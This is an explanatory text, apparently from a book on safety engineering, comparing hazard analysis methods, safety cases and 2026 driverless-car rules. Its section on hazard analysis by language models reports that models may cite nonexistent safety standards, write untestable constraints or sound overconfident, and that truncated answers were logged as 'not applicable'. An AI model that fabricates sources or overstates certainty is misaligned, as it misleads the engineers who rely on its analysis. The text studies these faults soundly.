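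### Two groups at one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service that monitors patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, analysed the service on the same day. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, which is structured brainstorming with "what if" questions, and the other spent six hours, including lunch, on a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

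| | SWIFT group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that needed further analysis. The SWIFT group identified five of these only in part and missed the other seven, including the risk that staff write down the wrong dose.

Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks with a method that biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the pond must hold many more fish. With partial matches counted as half, the groups had about 23 risks in common, which gives:

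N ≈ 61 × 72 / 23 ≈ 190

Together the groups found about 110 different risks, so both groups would have missed about 80 others. This figure is very rough because the method assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. A shared diagram and a few obvious risks would make the lists overlap more, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate. The figure also depends on what counts as the same risk, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first.

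Both groups also missed problems that the clinic already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the staff take blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, then dropped the subject because it did not fit the procedure. Many of these omissions probably came from the diagram both groups were given, which covered only the tasks under the service's direct control and so left out some of the worst risks.

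### Lists compared with real incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, came closer to the ideal test. Two hospital teams used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved a prescription for the wrong route into the body, and seven involved a dose the patient never received.

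A missed dose is one of the simplest medication errors, and the HAZOP guide word "no" would have prompted the teams to consider it. The incidents happened before the teams met, so they could also have found it by reading their own hospitals' reports. But 13 out of 22 is not a reliable estimate of FMEA's success rate, because the sample is small, staff don't report every incident, and those they reported caused little or no harm. FMEA could be better or worse at predicting deaths.

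Some of the disagreement between lists comes from the people doing the analysis, not the method. Potts and colleagues report that when Shebl's group asked two teams to apply FMEA to the same process, few risks appeared on both lists. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals predicted risks poorly with the method, but that pooling everyone's analyses improved the results significantly.

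Their study also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a real hazard. They had classed some of the participants' predictions as false alarms, but experts who reviewed these thought they might be credible risks. A predicted hazard that has never hurt anyone may be imaginary, or people may have been lucky so far. Researchers can therefore count the hazards a team missed more reliably than its false alarms.

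### How strong is the case for STPA?

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from the people who developed it. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) applied it to a system that warns pilots of a possible collision, compared the result with a fault tree by the research organization MITRE, and judged her own analysis more complete. She chose this example partly because a first-rate fault tree already existed, so STPA also had the advantage of being applied second.

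A blind test is more convincing. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, describes a pump control system for nuclear plants that had caused trouble although no component had failed. The STPA found the problem, which involved a turbine running too fast, and listed more than a dozen possible causes for a single dangerous command, including an enabling signal that arrives too late. But this is one success, and no second team used another method for comparison.

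Google also tried STPA. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a good result for little effort, but the incidents had already happened, so the engineers may have known what to look for.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three methods directly. They divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system, so that every method met every system once. The students listed safety requirements for the software:

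| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA took the students longest, but they still listed slightly more requirements per minute with it than with FMEA. The first row adds up to 100%, so a requirement that two groups found must have counted twice, unless the lists had nothing in common. That row therefore shows which method produced the longest lists. The second row is better evidence, because repeating one kind of requirement doesn't raise the score. Neither row shows whether the extra requirements would have prevented an accident. The students had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's research group also develops software for STPA.

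Outside researchers are more cautious about STPA. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three workshops, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. The participants tried four methods on automated or remotely controlled equipment and rated their effectiveness on a five-point scale. FMEA scored 3.70, STPA 3.83, and SAfER, which examines how people make decisions, 3.96. The differences are very small, and every workshop tried STPA last, at the end of a long day. Hassall and colleagues also searched the literature, kept 20 of more than 600 papers, and called the comparisons between old and new methods "quite equivocal". Teikari, who reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, was more positive about STPA and reported that in some systems it had revealed faults that older methods had missed.

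The evidence supports using STPA alongside an older method on a system with a lot of software, but it doesn't establish Leveson's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. *An STPA Primer* is right that few of the older methods have had a proper scientific evaluation either, so their long use is not a good reason to prefer them.

### What driverless cars met on the street

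The *STPA Handbook* says that analysts using STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early, whereas engineers previously discovered them only in operation. Koopman and Widen collected incidents involving driverless taxis and other automated cars, which give some idea of how much could not have been known in advance.

One self-driving taxi drove into the back of a jointed bus it was following because its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half. Any list of hazards for a car includes hitting the vehicle in front, and jointed buses are common in cities. It was much harder to predict that the software would detect the back half and then disregard it. But engineers can protect against a hazard without knowing every cause. For example, they could have required the car to brake for any large object close ahead, however the software interpreted it.

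Another taxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A hazard list doesn't need a separate entry for wet concrete if it already includes a car entering a closed road.

The taxis that blocked fire crews in San Francisco pose a different kind of hazard, because the people they endanger may be several streets away. A team that thinks only about crashes will miss this hazard, just as the clinic's staff missed problems outside their diagram. Talking to the fire department would probably have been enough to identify it. Eleven of the 74 incidents the department reported were in or near the Tenderloin, a small district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country.

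An analyst can find some hazards only by considering the whole fleet. After a nearby concert overloaded the mobile network, a group of driverless taxis all stopped at the same time. They had the same problem as the delivery robot, a lost connection, but it affected many vehicles at once. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen in an earthquake, when the network may fail just as ambulances need the roads.

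They also describe a danger that can arise without any car being in a hazardous state. Buses and trains are much safer than cars with human drivers. If driverless taxis are only as safe as human drivers and attract passengers from public transport, more people could die even if every taxi works as intended. It isn't obvious where an analysis of the car would include this risk.

Most of these hazards were foreseeable in general terms, though their exact circumstances often were not. The same is true of the accident in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, although the company tried to present it as an unforeseeable freak event. A team can't list every situation that might arise in an open environment, so it should write requirements that also hold in unlisted ones. This conclusion benefits from hindsight, however, and we can't tell from the incidents how many accidents the companies' own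 analyses prevented.

### Are rough probabilities better than none?

Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees and similar diagrams with failure rates to estimate how often an accident will happen. Leveson objects that it treats accidents as chains of random failures. A flawed requirement is not a random failure and has no failure rate. Operators don't fail at random either, because a confusing display will cause one operator after another to make the same mistake. The calculation can also leave out common-cause failures, such as when a cut in the maintenance budget weakens several barriers at once.

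These are good reasons to distrust the total. But once a team knows about a flaw, it can often estimate how often the dangerous circumstances occur. For example, the team working on the delivery robot could measure how often a lorry blocks the connection during a crossing. Defenders of the method can also reply that even rough numbers help engineers decide which hazard to tackle first.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, provide an unusually good test of this reply. Seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store, which supplied a fertilizer factory. All seven identified the most important hazardous events, a much better result than the clinic's. The teams were experienced, shared the same documents, and were dealing with a familiar technology. Six of them then estimated how often certain accidents would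 happen:

| Accident | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years |
| Ten-inch pipe ruptures | Once in 2,500 years | Once in 50 million years |
| Truck's tank ruptures catastrophically | Once in 4.3 million years | Once in 670 million years |

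Some of the differences arose simply because the teams took failure rates from different databases and assumed different lengths for one pipe, ranging from 5 to 1,500 metres.

Lauridsen and colleagues nevertheless found good agreement on the ranking. All six teams that calculated probabilities put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. They agreed less about the most likely accident. Four teams considered the ship's unloading arm the most likely to fail, while the other two thought a pipe rupture more than ten times as likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things had to go wrong, without considering how good each barrier was. It came close to reversing the order, ranking the rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the failure of the ship's arm among the least.

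So the reply is right when two risks differ by a factor of a thousand and the same team estimated both in the same way. It doesn't justify claiming that a plant will have a major accident less than once in a million years. When estimates differ this much, a company could meet almost any target by choosing a consultant whose estimate is low enough.

Scores are a poor substitute for estimates. FMEA teams often rate severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. Shebl and colleagues show that a failure rated 3, 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity of both by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216. The ranking therefore depends partly on the arithmetic of an arbitrary scale.

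### Studying what goes right

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel thinks safety specialists pay too much attention to failures. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, he wants to know why it goes right the other 9,999 times. His answer is that people constantly adjust their work to conditions their procedures don't cover. He calls the usual approach of minimizing what goes wrong Safety-I, and proposes Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right.

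Leveson's *Safety III* is largely a reply to Erik Hollnagel. She argues that his Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for the past seventy years, because they don't simply wait for failures and study them. She also objects to relying on workers' flexibility to make up for a bad design.

Hollnagel's advice is still useful for finding hazards, although Leveson is right about the history. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's test operators routinely encountered pedestrians away from crosswalks. Those encounters ended well, so an engineer would have learned of them by asking the operators about an ordinary evening rather than by studying crashes.

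Watching normal work has limits too. In the antibiotics study, a researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and mostly confirmed the teams' description of the process. The missed doses were found through incident reports. Observers also can't tell from a quiet shift whether the staff were safe or lucky, so someone still has to ask what would have happened if the staff had not adjusted in time.

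### Hazard analysis by language models

A thorough analysis takes time that many organizations don't have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial of FMEA in which staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight analyses, and dropped seven topics because the participants had no time. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models for some of the work.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for STPA in which the model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates four slots for every command, one for each kind of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip a category. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no slots for that controller's commands.

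They tested five models on a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions that each model listed per system ranged from 45 (GPT-4o) to 183 (Claude Sonnet 4). As in the experiment with students, a longer list is not necessarily better. Stronger models have since appeared. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of models that included the newer Claude Opus 4.8 identified all eight rules that Tetteh and colleagues had drawn up for running such a tool safely, while a weaker pair identified three.

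Tetteh and colleagues describe several typical errors. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, write a constraint that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe", or sound far more certain than it should. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke such errors. With no special instructions, 10% of the answers were fully acceptable. This rose to 80% when the instructions included 21 rules, such as not inventing sources and making every constraint measurable.

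Eight of one model's answers broke off partway through, and the tool recorded those entries as not applicable. The tool's records show what happened, but a hurried reader could take such an entry to mean the command is harmless. Because two models had given the same controllers different names, the tool also reported at first that they disagreed about everything.

These tests mainly measure whether an analysis is well formed and how much it contains. A better test would give a model the design of a system that later had an accident and check whether it finds the hazard. The accident would have to be absent from the model's training data. Using several models might help, as pooling several people's work did for Dallat and Salmon. But models from different companies can share a mistake, as the AI coding agents did when they made the same geometry error.

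### What a completed analysis justifies

A team that has completed a hazard analysis can report what it examined, which hazards it found and what it did about each one, but it can't rule out others. Both groups at the clinic completed their procedure, and each missed more than half of the hazards the other found.

A team can make a stronger claim about its hazard list if it has looked for hazards the list misses. It can compare the list with incident reports from similar systems and ask people outside the project, such as a fire department, what worries them. It can also have a second group repeat the analysis without seeing the first list. If the second group finds a new way for someone to die, the first analysis was incomplete, but if it adds only variations on known hazards, the team has some reason to think that few obvious ones remain.

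None of these studies measured whether hazard analysis reduces accidents compared with doing no analysis. Potts and colleagues explain that this would be difficult to measure, because an organization that analyses its hazards usually changes other things as well. The argument for the method is therefore based mostly on the hazards it reveals, such as a delivery robot that stops in front of traffic.

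## What must be shown before a system is released?

A regulator deciding whether a new machine may go on sale can't wait for centuries of clean operation, and can't be sure that the makers have found every hazard. The makers can, however, write a safety case, which explains why they think the machine is safe enough and includes their evidence. Koopman and Widen quote the UL 4600 definition, which requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A case for robots in one town therefore doesn't show that they are safe in another.

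### A safety case for the delivery robot

The delivery company's case starts with a *top claim*:

> On its approved routes, the fleet of 2,000 robots will cause no more than 0.01 serious injuries a year.

The top claim has one claim under it for each of the four hazards. The company divides the 0.01 among the hazards so that the total stays within the target. The figures are again invented.

| Claim | Injuries allowed per year | Evidence | Assumption to watch in service |
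|---|---|---|---|
| H1: The robots hardly ever get into the path of a vehicle | 0.006 | Route plans, tests of the second sensor when the first has failed, tests of the lost-connection rule | The connection drops in at most 1 crossing in 10,000 |
| H2: The robots have room to stop before they hit a person or a structure | 0.002 | Braking tests on wet and icy pavements | Brakes wear no faster than they did in the tests |
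| H3: The robots do not block people who can't get round them | 0.001 | Trials with wheelchair users, measured pavement widths | The widths on the map are still right |
| H4: The robots do not give off flames or toxic smoke | 0.001 | FMEA of the battery, a test in which one burning cell does not ignite the next | The supplier has not changed the cells |

The case also has to explain why these four hazards are enough, by describing how the company searched for others.

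Most of the allowance for H1 is already spent. With better routes, a second sensor and a rule that keeps the robots at the kerb in heavy rain, the company expected 0.0048 serious injuries a year. That leaves 0.0012 for robots that lose their connection in the middle of a road. The corrected rule sends such a robot to the nearest kerb it can safely reach. If the connection drops in 1 crossing in 10,000, this happens 600 times a year. Suppose that every failure of the rule leaves a robot in a vehicle's path, and that one in 50 of those events causes a serious injury. The rule can then fail once in 10,000 times:

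600 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 = 0.0012 a year

### Where the tests fit

To test the rule, the company needs 30,000 lost connections without a failure, according to the rule of three. It can simulate most of them, cutting the connection at different points of a crossing and in different traffic, and repeat a few hundred with a real robot on a closed road to check the simulation. If the company instead sent its robots on 30,000 ordinary crossings, the connection would drop in only about three of them, so even a perfect record would provide almost no evidence that the rule works.

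National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an American scientific advisory body, makes this a general principle. A clean test run should count only to the extent that the developers can explain what it implies for a particular critical property. The Council asks developers for three things:

- **Explicit claims.** Developers have to state which properties users can depend on, how far, and under what assumptions about the surroundings. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but one that wrongly shows "go" only once in 100 million hours.
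- **Evidence.** Developers have to argue from evidence that the system has these properties. The evidence usually combines tests with analysis.
- **Expertise.** The Council does not prescribe any method, so developers need to know the best existing practice and have a good reason when they depart from it.

Analysis can also reduce the amount of software reviewers have to check. Suppose the program that finds the kerb runs on its own processor and shares no memory with the program that handles grocery orders. A reviewer can then ignore the grocery program when checking the lost-connection rule. If the two programs share memory, a mistake in an order could in principle corrupt the robot's stored position, so the reviewer has to check both.

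Many certification schemes instead prescribe how developers must work, and some imply that the strictest process yields software that fails less than once in a billion hours. The Council wrote that such claims have "no scientific basis". It still wants evidence about the process, for example to show that the robot is running the version of the software that the team tested.

In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) builds on the Council's study and adds that an independent reviewer should be able to check a case with much less work than it took to write. The case should state any assumption the developers can't justify, such as the delivery company's guess that one dangerous event in 50 causes a serious injury.

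Jackson and the Council both want developers to start the case at the beginning of a project, when they can still choose a design that is easy to argue for and drop claims that nobody could support. The American aviation authority once specified an air traffic control system that would be down for no more than three seconds a year. Collecting the data to show that a system met this limit would have taken ten years, and the authority later relaxed it to five minutes. The Council accepts that some systems will be too complex for developers to make a convincing case at a reasonable cost. Developers then have to simplify these systems or, in some cases, not build them.

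### How safe is safe enough?

The delivery company chose the target of 0.01 itself, and a regulator may not agree that it is low enough. American and European regulators generally require an *absence of unreasonable risk*, while British ones want risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). In the United States, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how useful the product is, how many people it exposes, how badly and how often it could hurt them, and whether a safer design is feasible. These criteria do not set a numerical limit. American regulators also tend to apply the test to one feature at a time, and usually after complaints or injuries, so it has done little to restrict what companies release.

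A second threshold, which the German car industry calls a *positive risk balance*, is that a driverless car should cause less harm than human drivers. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017. It is easy to understand, and Waymo's crash record on city streets suggests that a company can meet it, at least for injuries. But before a new car is released, it has not driven enough miles for anyone to measure its death rate.

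The comparison with human drivers can also mislead. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a car that kept to the safest roads could beat the state average without driving any better than a person. Differences in equipment can skew the comparison too. If every driverless car has automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't, the driverless fleet may have fewer crashes even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis of an automated driving feature whose early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off.

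Koopman and Widen therefore want a driverless car to meet six conditions at once:

- It causes less harm than human drivers do in comparable cars and conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable people.
- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, and it copes well with other people's mistakes.
- Its makers follow the industry's safety standards.
- The risk from each of its behaviours is acceptable, not only the total.
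- Its makers deal with ethical problems, such as a company that uses its test drivers as scapegoats for immature technology.

They ask readers to imagine that driverless cars halve road deaths, but that everyone the cars kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. On a smaller scale, the delivery robots could stay within their limit of 0.01 even if every person they injured was a wheelchair user whom a robot had forced into the road.

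The condition about negligence follows from how courts treat people. A surgeon who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend herself by citing the patients she has saved, and Koopman and Widen want to hold a computer driver to the same standard. They also want companies to count crashes that were legally someone else's fault. A fleet that often brakes for no visible reason could have twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, with the driver behind legally at fault every time.

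The longer list faces a serious objection. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may reject this car even though it saves 900 lives overall. A regulator who bans it for that reason lets 900 more people die. Koopman and Widen mainly answer that the public won't accept such a car, which may be true but doesn't make the ban right.

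A better argument for their list is that engineers can check much of it early. They can count how often a car runs red lights in a few weeks of simulation and closed-track tests, long before anyone knows its death rate. They can usually also fix such behaviour without losing the car's benefits. The extra conditions are therefore sensible requirements for release. They are weaker grounds for withdrawing a car that has already proved to save many lives, if nobody knows how to correct the remaining problem.

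### The Nimrod's safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that people often write them to support a conclusion they have already reached. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe inside the fuselage, in an area the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

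The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone.

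In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the ministry left the safety case entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session while 40% of the risks were still open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

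The dangerous layout of pipes and fuel dated from the 1960s, so the safety case did not cause the fire. But Haddon-Cave considers the case the best opportunity anyone had to find the danger, and thinks it gave people a false sense of security instead.

The problem also occurred outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that railway companies relied on outside consultants for their safety cases, and that auditors checked the paperwork but seldom asked whether the case was adequate. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who has studied how safety cases go wrong, warns that a diagram may state that engineers have acceptably mitigated every identified hazard when the hazard log shows a more complicated situation.

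Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them, with several changes:

- Call them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- Have the regulator and the armed forces write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
- Keep them short and easy to understand, and concentrate on the worst hazards.

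He also agreed with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that a case for an existing system should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should list the areas that still need work. Kelly adds that every case needs someone skilled enough to attack its assumptions. Britain also created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement organization, counts this among the review's most significant results.

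A new name will probably change little by itself, but involving the people who use the machine could make a real difference. The delivery robot's remote operators would know from ordinary shifts how often their video freezes, and could have asked what a robot does if it is halfway across a road when that happens.

Lord Cullen's solution reconciles Haddon-Cave's demand for brevity with Jackson's demand for completeness. The case is short, but it points to the methods the company used and to where a reader can find the details.

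### Measurements that can prove the case wrong

A team is less likely to write a self-fulfilling safety case if it has to state in advance what would refute the case. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, propose doing this with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise the case. The share of groceries that arrive on time is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

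For the delivery robot, a useful indicator is how often the connection drops during a crossing. The fleet makes about 115,000 crossings a week, so at the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 the company should see about 12 dropped connections a week. It might set the threshold at 25. If the assumed rate is correct, the count would exceed 25 in fewer than one week in a thousand.

Suppose a phone company then removes a mast, and the connection drops in 1 crossing in 2,000. The lost-connection rule still works, but the robots need it five times as often. The expected injuries from this cause rise from 0.0012 to 0.006 a year. With the 0.0048 from the other causes, H1 alone now exceeds the target for all four hazards combined. The robot company would see about 58 dropped connections in the first week and know that its assumption was wrong. A serious injury from H1 would take about 93 years on average to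 occur.

The National Research Council gives a similar example from industry. Engineers accept a protection system that fails once in a thousand demands because they assume the plant will need it no more than ten times a year. After a few months, they notice that the plant needs it far more often. The Council advises taking the system out of service, or adding another protection, until somebody has shown that the original system is adequate under the new conditions. The delivery company could keep its robots away from crossings with poor reception until it had done the same.

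A single incident does not always refute a safety claim. If the safety case allows one incident of a given kind per 100 million kilometres, the first may be within that limit, and only the record of the whole fleet can show whether incidents are happening too often.

Indicators are also limited because a company can measure only what it has thought of. The Nimrod's operators could have counted fuel leaks, but only if someone had seen the leaks as a danger. A company that chooses its own thresholds may also set them so high that no measurement crosses them, so an outside reviewer should check the thresholds as well as the claims.

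Software updates can make a case out of date too. The Council wants developers to check after each change which evidence still holds, though ideally they can reuse most of it. A company that updates its cars every week therefore has a strong reason to keep the case short and well organized.

### What the 2026 rules require

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, a company's procedures for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. The draft that a working party approved in January required the safety case to contain claims, arguments and evidence that the car is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated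 Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Carmakers must also show that their simulations and other test methods are credible, and report how their cars perform after release.

The rules do not reduce safety to a single measure of performance, as the law firm Sidley noted of the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules combine two of the thresholds, requiring a car to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The second requirement is stricter than a comparison with the average driver.

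The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a driverless car produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. The European Union and Britain also backed the rules. The working party's secretary expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although WAM had reported that this would take only about a month.

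Under mutual recognition, the quality of each country's review matters a great deal. If one authority approves a weak safety case because the paperwork is in order, the car can go on sale in dozens of countries. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft passed that kind of review.

In Europe, carmakers already need a government certificate before they can sell a new type of vehicle, so a safety case can become part of that approval. Britain's Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that driverless cars qualify either through international approval or by showing at least an equivalent level of safety.

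In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal test standards, and no federal regulator approves a car before release, as Koopman and Widen explain. The American vote for the UN rules did not by itself change this. In a request for public comment on the draft (NHTSA, 2026), the federal car safety regulator asked how the American position could relate to any future domestic action. Steven Shladover, a retired researcher on automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that companies should have to submit a safety case, with measured evidence for each hazard, and wait for approval from federal or state regulators before they put driverless cars on the road.

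## Does the method hold when behaviour is learned from data?

Somebody wrote the delivery robot's two-second rule, so an analyst could read it, ask when it would be dangerous, and rewrite it. The robot reads the pedestrian signal with a neural network. Engineers show the network thousands of labelled photographs of signals, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called *parameters*, until most of its answers match the labels. The network may work very well, but nobody wrote the rule it follows, and usually nobody can work out that rule from the parameters.

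### What a trained network lacks

An engineer might specify the task as "report red whenever the pedestrian signal is red", but the network receives a grid of pixels, and nobody can say exactly which grids contain a red pedestrian signal. Engineers train a network because they cannot write that rule themselves. The labelled photographs replace the specification, and they cover only the scenes that somebody photographed. The chapter *Safety* concludes that learned models have no meaningful functional specification, and that engineers may not even be able to say what would make one correct. It is therefore hard to call a wrong answer a bug, and nobody can prove that the network does its whole task correctly.

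Engineers usually report an average score instead. Suppose the network reads the signal correctly in 99.9% of 100,000 test photographs. Forty of the photographs show an illuminated advertisement beside the signal at night, and the network misreads all forty. Those errors lower its score by only 0.04 percentage points, yet a robot that passes such an advertisement on its route could misread the signal every evening. A separate score for night-time scenes with advertisements would reveal the problem. The textbook recommends such scores, but engineers can only add this one if they have already thought of advertisements as a possible source of error.

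Researchers also measure *robustness*, which is whether small changes to an input change the answer. A network f is robust at an input x if, for every other input x′,

d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here d measures how different two images are, and ε is the largest difference that should not matter. Choosing d is difficult because rain on the lens, a tilted signal and a few stickers all change the pixels in different ways. Engineers need hazard analysis again to decide which changes the robot is likely to meet. No useful network is robust everywhere, because almost identical images on either side of the boundary between "red" and "walk" get different answers. A robust answer can also be wrong, since the network might read the advertisement as a walk signal in every slightly altered version of the photograph.

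Suppose the engineers add photographs of advertisements to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can change every parameter, including those that helped the network recognise ordinary signals, so the engineers have to repeat their old tests and rely less on the old record in situations that the tests don't cover.

The textbook recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system to stay safe when the model is wrong. Even if the network reports "walk", an ordinary program could keep the robot at the kerb until the radar also shows that traffic has stopped. The textbook also suggests feeding wrong predictions into a running system to check that it copes. On a closed road, the delivery company could force the network's answer to "walk" while a car approaches and see whether the robot stays at the kerb. This approach works well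 when a simple, independent check exists, but it is harder to apply when one network controls the whole machine.

### A drone that learned to fly

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted STPA, the hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands, to a network of that kind. Their example is a small delivery drone in a simulated forest. It learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries out actions and software gives it a numerical reward r after each step. Training searches for the *policy*, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, with the highest expected total reward:

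E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The factor γ, here 0.99, gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The reward has to cover everything the designers want, including safety. If a crash subtracts only a few points, a policy that sometimes crashes but saves time can still get the highest total.

An ordinary STPA examines the rules by which each controller chooses its commands. The drone has no readable rules and no separate parts for navigation and obstacle avoidance, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission instead of the controller:

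1. Define the losses and hazards, as in any STPA.
2. Divide the mission into phases. For the drone these are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.
3. Train the network on the whole mission, then test each phase separately.
4. Ask the four STPA questions about each phase. For obstacle avoidance, the drone might not avoid a tree, might swerve when nothing is there, might react too late, or might turn too weakly.
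5. Search for the causes by experiment, adding wind, sensor noise or delays in steps and examining the flights that go wrong.
6. Turn the results into limits on use and changes to the training.
7. Retrain the network and return to step 2.

The losses were injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. One of the three hazards was coming closer than 25 centimetres to an obstacle. After 20 million training steps, the researchers tested how often the drone got past a single tree in different winds:

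| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. Most failures came from turning too weakly, although in a medium wind the drone also sometimes turned too sharply.

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of a fixed size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. This is too generous. They judged each condition on about 20 flights, so a 95% success rate means one failure in 20. A drone that failed in one flight out of five would still have about a 7% chance of failing at most once in 20 flights. Even in still air, where every flight counted as a success, the drone came closer to the tree than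 the 25-centimetre minimum. The researchers had defined this as a hazardous state, but the success rate didn't show it.

In response to the finding, they changed the reward to penalize flying too close and added training stages with increasing wind, but left the results for a later paper. So the study shows that the method can find a weakness in a learned policy, but not yet that these changes fix it.

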